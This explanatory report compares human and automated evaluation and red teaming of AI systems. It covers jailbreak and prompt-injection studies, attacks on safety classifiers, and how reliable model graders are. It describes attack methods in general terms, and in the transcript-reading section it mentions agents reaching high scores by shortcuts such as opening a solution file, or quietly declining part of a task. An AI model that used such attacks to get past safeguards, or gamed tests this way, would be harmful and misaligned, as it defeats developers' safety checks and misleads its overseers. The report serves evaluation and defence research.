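# What skilled human evaluators catch that automated AI evaluation misses

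## What do human and automated evaluators of AI systems do?

Evaluating an AI system means testing it to find out what it can do, how it behaves and where it fails. The system being tested is called the target. Most targets are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Others are AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Developers test their models before release and often afterwards, and government institutes, outside firms and academics test them too.

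Both people and programs evaluate AI systems. Automated evaluation is scoring without direct human judgement of whether each item is correct, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Language models now often do this scoring, and they often write the questions too. Whether a skilled person would catch something these programs miss depends on what the person and the programs each do.

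Much evaluation is adversarial. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. In automated red teaming, an AI model or a search program writes and refines the attacks. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker gets the target to fail. The two rates can differ greatly. An attacker who tries a hundred times in each of ten scenarios, and succeeds once in each, has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

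### The six steps of an evaluation

An evaluation involves six tasks: choosing which concerns to test, building the test situation, producing inputs, judging the outputs, checking that judgement, and deciding what the result means. People and programs can both contribute to each task, though not equally. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

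Choosing what to evaluate takes knowledge of the world in which the system will be used. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting from hypotheses about what the risk is, who would be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for people who use language models as graders, also asks whether the thing should be measured at all. A program can help by brainstorming, but a person still has to decide what sort of goal is worth pursuing. For *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues gave a language model two sample goals for an attacker and asked for 200 more.

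Then someone has to build the situation, which may be a single question for a chatbot or, for an agent, a mock office with files, an inbox and a database. Much of the human work is removing ambiguity. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. A domain expert is someone with professional training in the field the answer is about, such as a clinician, lawyer or software maintainer. Programs run the situation many times and reset it between runs, so that files left by one attempt don't help the next.

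The difference in scale between human and automated evaluators is most obvious when they produce inputs. A person writes a message, reads the reply and thinks of another. A program can write hundreds of thousands of messages, though many may be variations on the same few ideas.

Ordinary code, a language model or a person can judge the outputs. Code can compare an answer with a stored one or check the result of an agent's actions. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, code can check whether the reservation exists in the database. Free text is harder for code to judge because a good answer can take many forms, so evaluators use a human reader or a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's output (many papers call it an LLM judge).

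All of these evaluators make mistakes, so somebody has to check their judgements. A false negative is a real failure that the evaluation passes as acceptable, and a false positive is an acceptable output that it marks as a failure. Anthropic reports false positives in a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991 and further digits. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the test and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent. False negatives are harder to catch because people have a reason to investigate a low score like that, but not to recheck an answer that passed.

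To check an automated grader, people usually grade a representative sample themselves and compare the results, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. Researchers often report the match as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement can be misleading because two graders who each pass nine in ten answers at random will agree on 82% of them, even though their kappa is 0. Evaluators can also run several model graders on the same answer and look at the disagreements, but this doesn't reveal errors that all the graders make.

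The last step is deciding what the result means. A program can calculate the margin of error and compare a score with a threshold, but people set the threshold and decide whether to delay a release. They also have to deal with findings that no existing rule covers. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, after a red-teaming campaign at OpenAI, staff determine which examples violate an existing policy. If no policy applies, the staff consider writing one or changing how the model should behave.

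### Automated forms

The simplest automated evaluation is a fixed test set with an answer key. Every model gets the same questions, and a program reports the percentage of answers that match the key. This is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it lets anyone compare two models. But the questions may have appeared in a model's training data, and once the best models all score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them. In security evaluations, the fixed set is a list of known attacks, and real attackers can try others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past all of them by adapting their attacks to each defence.

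To score open-ended answers, evaluators give a model grader a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the procedure. The grader receives the original question, the answer and either a reference answer or a rubric, along with a prompt asking for a structured assessment of qualities such as correctness and completeness. Anthropic advises grading each criterion in a separate call and letting the grader return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that graders can have biases unrelated to the rubric, favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output, although a later study found no sign of the preference for length.

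An automated red teamer works in a loop with the target rather than only grading its responses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, an attacking model of the same name built at OpenAI. GPT-Red receives a goal and some information about the situation, then writes an attempt. A tool runs the attempt against the target and returns the target's response, along with feedback from model graders. GPT-Red revises the attempt and repeats the process until it submits a final version or runs out of time. Separate checks reject attempts that break the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering something that a real attacker could not reach. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against varied targets that were learning to resist it at the same time. In one set of scenarios, it found more working attacks than human red teamers had.

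The same kind of loop can serve a more open-ended purpose in an auditing agent, which is an AI agent that investigates another model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's auditing agents, for example, put models through long adversarial conversations in which a second model plays the user.

### Human forms

Organisers of expert red teaming first choose the testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for people with expertise in natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with disinformation and bias. The organisers then choose which version of the model to test, such as an early one without safeguards to learn what the model can do, or a late one to learn whether the safeguards work. The instructions are often open-ended when the aim is to discover new risks. Testers record the conversation, the type of problem, how serious they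 think it is and why. In this kind of work, testers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI afterwards built automated tests to detect departures from the approved voice.

In an open competition, the organiser sets the targets and lets anyone try. Nasr and colleagues ran one online with more than 500 participants. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for each weakness they find and report. In both, the organiser gives up control over the methods, and largely over who takes part, in exchange for more variety.

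Expert grading is more like marking exams. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* is a careful example, though it tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. Three evaluators (a beginner, an advanced practitioner and an expert) independently and blindly compared the chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to 70 real questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. Two other investigators identified the most clinically important errors, a separate task from scoring.

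The least structured form is the free reading of transcripts, which are complete records of attempts, including the model's messages, its use of tools and the results. The reader may start with no particular failure in mind. Anthropic's guide says that the company does not take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. Readers find models that misunderstood the instructions, quietly declined part of the task, or reached a high score by a shortcut, such as opening a solution file left in the test environment. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), from British and American government institutes, treats such reading as a way to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

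Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so programs scan them too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends writing a rubric for the behaviour of interest, such as an agent deleting a database, and testing the program's labels against human annotators' labels. This works well for behaviour that somebody has already thought to name, but it is model grading with a rubric and no longer includes open-ended reading.

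### One medication answer, read twice

The two routes can give different results. For example, *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots that answer rheumatology patients' questions from uploaded treatment guidelines. According to one answer, no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. This matched the guideline but not the current approvals, which had since changed.

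Suppose this answer goes to a model grader. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) prints the instructions for one that scores drug information. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and judges only factual correctness. It returns "Yes" if the two answers convey the same facts, "Partial" if the chatbot's answer covers some of them or has a minor error that doesn't change the clinical conclusion, and "No" otherwise. The verdict therefore depends on the reference answer. If its writer looked up the current approvals, the grader can catch the error. If the writer relied on the same old guideline, the answers agree and the grader returns "Yes", a false negative. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thai, scored correctness, completeness and risk separately. Extra criteria like these would help with other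 problems, but would not by themselves reveal that the reference was out of date.

A pharmacist who reads the same sentence may know of the newer approvals from following this area, or can look them up, and can doubt the reference answer as well as the chatbot's. The pharmacist may also notice that the error could discourage a patient from asking about a treatment that is available. This consequence isn't in the grader's instructions, though someone could add it to a rubric afterwards.

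The pharmacist can be wrong too. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), leading models of the time beat clinical pharmacists on set questions about reviewing prescriptions. The study suggests this may be because pharmacists train in particular areas of treatment. A pharmacist from another specialty could easily miss the JAK inhibitor error. In the rheumatology study, however, a language model agreed only weakly with physicians on how closely each answer followed the guidelines. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that the reliability of model graders varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the model, and concluded that they complement expert evaluation but do not replace it.

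### Early work, 2022 to 2024

These methods were developed on models far weaker than today's, so the early figures are only of historical interest. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, a rate of 3.7%. Further training of the question-writing model raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word. The paper presented the method as a complement to manual testing. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported 38,961 attacks by 324 people on Anthropic's models. Reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. In November 2024 OpenAI released two papers. Beutel and colleagues addressed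 the repetition by rewarding the attacking model for attempts that differed from its earlier ones, while Ahmad and colleagues described how prompts from human testers could seed larger automated tests. OpenAI introduced both papers in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), where it also warned that people would need more and more knowledge to judge the risks of a model's output as models improved.

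### Skilled evaluators and crowd workers

The 324 people in the Anthropic study were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template, which the pay scheme encouraged. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise the workers had. This was a problem when an attack asked about weapons or chemistry, because a layperson can't tell whether the model's answer would work. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the collection.

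Skilled evaluators are domain experts and people with practice in breaking AI systems. Their skill doesn't have to come from a degree. For example, Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on social data in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who did not. For some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, a broad sample of ordinary readers may be the better judge.

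Papers often use "human baseline" for both crowd workers and experts, although the two groups differ greatly. An attacking program that outperforms crowd workers may still do worse than a professional red teamer. Likewise, a model grader can match crowd workers in judging which of two chat replies reads better, but that is very little evidence that it would match a pharmacist in judging a drug interaction.

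## Who finds more failures when people and machines attack the same system?

People beat automated attackers in the direct comparisons published in 2024 and October 2025, but automated attackers clearly won in two comparisons published since July 2026. A fifth study, from April 2025, mostly compares people who wrote attack scripts with people who typed their attacks by hand, and the script writers did better.

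That summary oversimplifies the change. In a fair comparison, people and machines would attack the same version of the same system, with the same goal, feedback and judge, and a similar budget. None of the five studies meets all these conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the general problem of when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of a system's safety or an attack's strength.

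Human and AI red teamers also often start from different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for humans tend to be long and specific to a field, and usually concern a system that the tester uses through a chat window. Instructions for AI agents more often cover harm in general, and the agents attack many kinds of system through a programming interface.

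### Conversations against single messages, 2024

The first comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences against jailbreaks, all on the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The attackers tried to get the model to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

Most of the human attackers had red teamed at least three leading language models before release. Up to three of them tried each request, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and then a model grader, GPT-4o, checked the apparent successes. The automated attacks came from six existing programs run with their default settings. A request counted as a success for the programs if any of the six succeeded.

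| Defence | Requests on which people succeeded | Requests on which any of six programs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

People broke all four defences more often than the programs did, in three cases by more than 40 percentage points. But each program had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap came from human skill and how much from the format. An automated multi-turn attack existed, but its code was not public when the researchers ran their tests.

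Two of the six programs had an advantage over the people because they could use the model's internal values, which the people never saw. The zero for CYGNET is the least comparable number in the table, because Li and colleagues took it from an earlier paper instead of running the programs against that defence themselves. They warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

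The study does support the narrower conclusion that, at the time, a low automated success rate was poor evidence that a defence would hold against people. For example, CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often.

### People with scripts and people without, April 2025

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, had far more data but much less control over it. They analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free practice site that the security company Dreadnode runs. In a typical challenge, a language model has a secret in its instructions and the user tries to extract it. The records covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

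Users eventually solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases with automated approaches and 47.6% with manual ones, where a case is one user trying one challenge. Overall, just under 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

In this study, "automated" attacks still involved a person, who chose the challenge, set up the script, and often worked by hand as well. Of the 347 cases with any automation, 160 were purely automated and had a success rate of 76.9%. The other 187 mixed scripts with manual sessions and had a success rate of 63.1%. Many of the most skilled people may have been on the automated side, so these results don't show that skilled people did worse.

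Only 5.2% of the cases involved automation. Mulla and colleagues usually describe this as 5.2% of users, but the arithmetic fits cases better. Users tried just under four challenges each, which makes about 6,600 cases, and the 347 automated cases are 5.2% of that. Either way, the few users who chose to automate probably differed from the rest in skill and determination.

The method of sorting sessions adds to the problem. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure. They then used a trained classifier and two language models to help with the less obvious cases. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so persistence accounts for part of the 22-point difference.

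Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Because this compares the two approaches within each challenge, people with scripts picking easier problems can't explain the difference. However, several challenges had only one or two automated solutions, and the comparison doesn't adjust for skill.

Successful attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes for people working without scripts and 11.6 minutes for those using them. Mulla and colleagues suggest that human intuition allows creative leaps, but they also offer the simpler explanation that hardly anyone writes a script for a problem they can solve by hand in a few minutes. One of their examples fits the creative explanation badly. On a challenge they class as systematic exploration, where automation should do well, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8.

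### Hundreds of people against one search, October 2025

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison. Their human contest and automated attack shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of an AI agent, a defence and a task. The agent works in a simulated office with tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker tries to hijack it by prompt injection.

The automated attacker was a search program. A language model proposed new versions of earlier attempts, the program tried them on the target, and a second model scored how close each came to succeeding. The program kept the best attempts and some others for variety, then repeated the process for up to 800 queries per scenario.

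At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded on 20 (69%). At the time, this was strong evidence that automated testing alone would miss real weaknesses.

The result was weaker evidence that people were better attackers, because several hundred people could try a scenario while the automated search had one run. Suppose each contestant has a 1% chance of breaking a scenario. If 300 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Suppose the search has a 30% chance in a single run. It is thirty times as likely to succeed as any one contestant, but it will usually fail on a scenario that the group almost always breaks. Ten independent runs would raise its chance to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

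Real attempts are less independent than this. Contestants may share ideas, and repeated runs of one program can get stuck in the same place. Still, Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of their search and thought that several independent runs would improve it significantly. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so it might have been better to use the remaining budget on new runs.

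Counting queries has the same problem. The contestants as a group needed fewer queries than the search to reach a given success rate, but this calculation gives each participant a separate budget and leaves out the queries of everyone who failed.

It is fairer to compare the search with individuals, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, and the search, at 69%, did better than the other two. The gap between the search and the best person is about two scenarios, and people put more effort into some scenarios than others. This is too little data to rank the search against a top contestant, though it was evidently in the same range.

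The incentives also differed. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and gave higher scores to shorter attacks, so contestants had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. To score, they had to achieve the attacker's goal and still let the agent finish its original task. The automated search only had to achieve the attacker's goal, and the researchers counted human successes by that easier standard in the main paper.

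Success rates per submission from this contest are close to useless for judging either side. Nasr and colleagues ran pairs of challenges that were identical except for the defence, and contestants often had a higher success rate with the defence in place. On one pair, the rate against the model Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defence to 43.7% with it. This is probably because different people tried the two versions or contestants reused what had worked before, since the defence is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker.

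### Which people count as the human baseline?

Human attackers vary so much that people can look strong or weak in a study depending on the human baseline it uses. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts.

An earlier Anthropic contest had similarly few winners. Participants tried to get past classifiers, separate models that screen a conversation and block harmful content. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 in rewards. Only one team passed all the levels with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question.

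Human red teaming would look nearly worthless if judged by the average over all 339 people, and formidable if judged by the best result, which took hundreds of people to produce. The best result is more useful for judging whether a defence will survive on the open internet, because real attackers are also numerous and only one has to succeed. But someone deciding whether to hire one more tester or run one more program needs to know what a typical skilled tester would add.

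Skill at breaking models is also different from knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Their red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers therefore dropped the time limit, and the team spent 240 hours in total. The red teamers recovered the information on 51.2% of 43 questions, against 25.6% for the six programs combined. The human rate was slightly below the lowest in the main experiment, but the different set-ups make the two hard to compare. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need experience in the field to recover highly technical knowledge. They did not test biologists, so the size of that effect is unknown.

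The two comparisons from 2026 used different human baselines. OpenAI compared its attacker with the average human result, and Anthropic compared its attacker with the best human result.

### OpenAI's trained attacker, July 2026

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacking model, on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. These scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The researchers removed the contestants' attacks and asked AI models to write new ones against GPT-5.1, which had also been a target in the contest.

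They tested the automated side in three forms:

- GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, wrote a single attack without access to the target. Its average success rate was about the same as that of the human red teamers.
- GPT-5.5 could try its attacks on the target and revise them. It did much better.
- GPT-Red, which had both access to the target and special training, did best and was well ahead of the people.

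In the first result, a general model matched the human average without seeing a single reply. Less than a year earlier, a purpose-built search had used hundreds of queries to perform about as well as a good contestant. The other two results show that access and training each improved performance, so a more capable underlying model alone does not explain GPT-Red's lead over people.

The size of the lead may not reflect relative skill. The human attacks came from an earlier contest, so the contestants could not respond to GPT-Red. The average human success rate also includes weak contestants. GPT-Red receives unusually rich feedback, often including the probabilities that the target assigned to its words. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models up to GPT-5.5, so GPT-Red may already have practised on GPT-5.1 or a very similar model.

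Even so, these advantages are part of the reason to use an automated attacker. A developer can give its own attacker this kind of access and let it practise for far longer than any person could. OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as for the corresponding stage of its recent production models. Developers care more about whether GPT-Red finds more failures before release than whether it is more talented than a person.

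OpenAI later replayed the human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6, a model it had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks. None succeeded, though the automated grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red could still break the model, but in fewer than 4% of attempts. These results suggest that a stored collection of human attacks quickly loses its value as a test. They don't show that people would fail against GPT-5.6, because the contestants had written their attacks for older models, while GPT-Red could adapt to the new one.

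Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. They also report that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. People had their large advantage in 2024 on multi-turn attacks.

### Anthropic's attacker against the best human submissions, October 2026

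Anthropic's comparison is harder to explain away because it used a more demanding human baseline and set the test in advance. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and abandoned targets, the company announced in February 2026 that it wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. The method had to work against the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would succeed if its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. It was only moderately confident of achieving this by January 2027.

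Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports in an October 19 update that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company had run bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It then tested its automated system on the same 8 bounty questions against the same 3 generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

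Anthropic published a longer account in November and named the system Anvil. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, write that it uses Claude to search for jailbreaks on its own and to design better safeguards. A Chinese news report on Anthropic's account, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives some of the figures. In the 23 winning pairs, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had.

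The report also shows how hard the task was for people. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, testers worked for a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic's classifiers had by then resisted a lot of red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a version of the system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an undefended model would give.

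So "beating the best human submission" sometimes meant beating a weak jailbreak, or perhaps none at all. Although this makes 23 out of 24 less impressive as a contest score, it makes the result more important for safety testing, because the automated system found serious weaknesses on questions where paid outsiders had found little.

智东西 reports two further tests. In cybersecurity, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours each. In a test of whether a model could be made to leak information about its reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantive leak, while human experts needed about 102,200.

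In the second figure, the automated side made far fewer attempts than people did, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Nasr and colleagues warned in 2025 that comparisons by number of attempts tend to be unfair to automated attackers, which often make many times more attempts than people. But the second figure measures the time to a first success, which can depend heavily on luck, and each side has only one such event. The total of 102,200 requests also suggests that the experts were using their own scripts.

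More broadly, "human" evaluation in 2026 may include help from AI. Bounty participants can use AI tools, and some probably did. If so, Anthropic's comparison is still useful, but it was between an automated system Anthropic had built itself and outsiders who had some automation and less access.

The roadmap leaves out other details needed to judge whether the comparison was fair: the computing budget, how much Anvil could learn about the classifiers, and whether it could use the human submissions. Anthropic would have had most or all of those submissions by the time it finished the comparison. The 24 pairs are also not independent tests, since they reuse 8 questions and the classifier generations are presumably related. Anthropic also judged the outcome itself. A lead in 23 pairs is large enough to withstand some grading errors, but a hidden advantage in access could have affected every pair.

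### What the five comparisons support

The table sets out the conditions side by side. "People" means the human side in each study and "programs" the automated side.

| Comparison | Access to the target | Budget | Incentive for people | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | People: conversations. Programs: one message each, though two of the six could use the model's internal values | People: up to three testers, 30 minutes each per request. Programs: default settings | Work in a professional red team | Share of 240 harmful requests that the target answered | People 51.7% to 87.9%; programs combined 0% to 68.3% |
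| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | The same challenges, through a chat page or a programming interface | Chosen by each user; sessions averaged 8.0 manual attempts or 472.5 automated ones | Practice and some competition events | Share of cases in which a user eventually solved a challenge | Manual 47.6%; automated or mixed 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | People: a live view of the agent's actions, but no information about defences. Program: the target's output and a critic's score | People: usually fewer than 500 per scenario. Program: one run of up to 800 queries | $20,000 in prizes, with higher scores for short attacks | Share of 29 scenarios with at least one success | People together 100%; best individual 75%; program 69% |
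| Wallace and colleagues, July 2026 | People: contest conditions. GPT-Red: repeated trials on the target with detailed feedback | People: an earlier public contest. GPT-Red: training on the scale of a production model | Public contest | Average attack success rate against GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red well ahead of people |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | The same questions and classifiers; no details of what each side could see | People: weeks to months. Program: 24 to 48 hours, computing budget not given | Bounty payments | A better jailbreak than the other side's best, for each of 24 pairs | Program won 23 and tied 1 |

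The numbers in the last column don't form a trend line, because the targets, tasks and people changed each time. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between October 2025 and October 2026. Both set the automated attacker against the best result from a large group of people. The attacker fell short of that group on 9 of 29 scenarios in 2025 and on none of 24 pairs in 2026. The tasks differed (prompt injection in 2025, jailbreaks in 2026), and Anvil may have had a much larger budget. But the earlier attacker was already about level with a good individual, and the models behind such systems improved a great deal during that year. So a real change in who wins is much more likely than a series of flukes in experimental design.

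It is less certain how far the change extends. In both wins, the same company built the attacker, owned the target and ran the comparison. The companies had good reasons to want a strong attacker, and Anthropic had less temptation to exaggerate because its result meant admitting that its own classifiers had serious weaknesses. It would still be valuable for an outside group to repeat the comparison with equal access for both sides. The results are also little evidence of how well a small evaluation team's attack programs would do, since those may be much weaker than GPT-Red or Anvil.

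All five studies also gave the attackers a specific goal and a way to recognise success. The goal was to extract a particular secret, get an answer to a particular question, or make an agent take a particular action. Automated attackers can practise such tasks thousands of times, and the 2026 evidence favours them on these tasks. A developer that relied only on human red teamers for this kind of testing would now probably miss failures that a strong automated attacker could find in a day or two. None of the studies measured whether people or machines are better at noticing a kind of problem nobody had asked about.

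## Do people still find kinds of failure that automated attackers overlook?

People are probably still better than automated attackers at thinking of new kinds of harm to test for, but the best-known exercises behind that belief didn't include automated attackers for comparison. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people no longer have a clear lead in finding attack strategies. Discussions of human "creativity" in red teaming often conflate these two abilities with a third, finding new wordings.

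Suppose a bank has a chatbot that explains benefits to its employees, and it asks testers to make the chatbot reveal a colleague's salary. One tester finds a new wording, a way of phrasing the request that nobody has tried. Another finds a new strategy, a way past the refusal that works with many wordings and for other secrets too. A third notices that the chatbot will suggest shares to buy, which is a new kind of harm. The first two testers could have worked for weeks without finding it because they were looking for salaries.

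The share tips come from a real case, described in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, put its staff-benefits chatbot through a Singaporean testing scheme. The testers used Thai, English, Thai in Roman letters, and a mixture of Thai and English. In reply to one question in Thai, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that could pass for investment guidance. It is unclear from the article whether people or programs wrote the questions, so the case illustrates a new kind of harm but doesn't show which of them is better at finding one. Choosing to test mixed Thai and English is also a kind of discovery, because someone has to think of a situation before anyone can attack a system in it.

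### How researchers measure novelty and diversity

An attack is novel if it differs from what was already known, and a set of attacks is diverse if the attacks differ from one another. Researchers most often measure diversity as the average distance between the texts of all pairs of attacks in the set. They use an embedding model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then treat the lists as arrows and calculate the distance between two of them as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

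Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, used a visual version of this. Their system has one AI agent that attacks a target and another that reads research papers and turns them into new attacks. They plotted the successful prompts from three randomly chosen risk areas. AutoRedTeamer's prompts were more spread out than those of PAIR, an earlier automated attacker, and closer to the prompts in a test set curated by people.

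A second measure is coverage, the share of categories on a list for which the attacker produces something. Zhou and colleagues gave their program the names of 314 risk categories from an existing taxonomy and had it write test cases for them. Good coverage shows that an attacker isn't asking about only one subject, such as bombs. But because the program got its categories from the list, its coverage score can't show whether the list leaves out a kind of failure.

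The third measure is transfer, or whether an attack that worked on one target also works on others. If an attacker has found a different weakness in each target, its attacks will mostly succeed only on the targets it designed them for, whereas attacks that use one general trick will succeed on all of them. Transfer is better evidence of strategy than the distance between texts is, though an attack may also fail to transfer because its wording happened to suit one model.

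None of the three is much use for recognising a new kind of harm, and distance between texts is particularly poor. A program can try the same trick in conversations about cooking, tax law and football, and the texts will be far apart even though the strategy and the harm are the same. Changing the country named in a request for a short story barely alters the text, but the new story may contain an ethnic stereotype that no earlier test would have revealed. A reader has to know something about the country to see that this change matters more than a change of topic.

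### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

An automated attacker that learns from reward tends to settle on whatever works first, a problem researchers call mode collapse. If every success earns the same reward, training makes one reliable trick more and more frequent and provides no incentive to find others. An early example was the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues, which produced repetitive questions. Beutel and colleagues introduced a reward for variety as an early remedy.

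OpenAI instead varied the models its attacker trained against. In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defending model, and it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They then trained it against many defenders, including some highly resistant to different types of attack. This changes which strategy earns the most reward. Suppose a trick works on three of nine targets. An attacker that always uses it succeeds a third of the time, while one that first works out which target it faces and then picks a suitable trick can do much better.

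It also mattered that the defenders kept learning. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever a defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and it was more prone to collapse.

The evidence for specialised attacks comes from an early training run against nine fixed defenders. The researchers tested the attacks that GPT-Red had found against each defender on the other eight. Many didn't carry over, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses particular to each model. This is good evidence that the attacks hadn't all collapsed into one strategy, but it doesn't show how many distinct strategies there were. Specialisation wasn't complete in later training either, since attacks from GPT-Red's main run also worked on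 models outside its training, and up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues assessed diversity within a single scenario by reading the attacks, and judged it to be strong.

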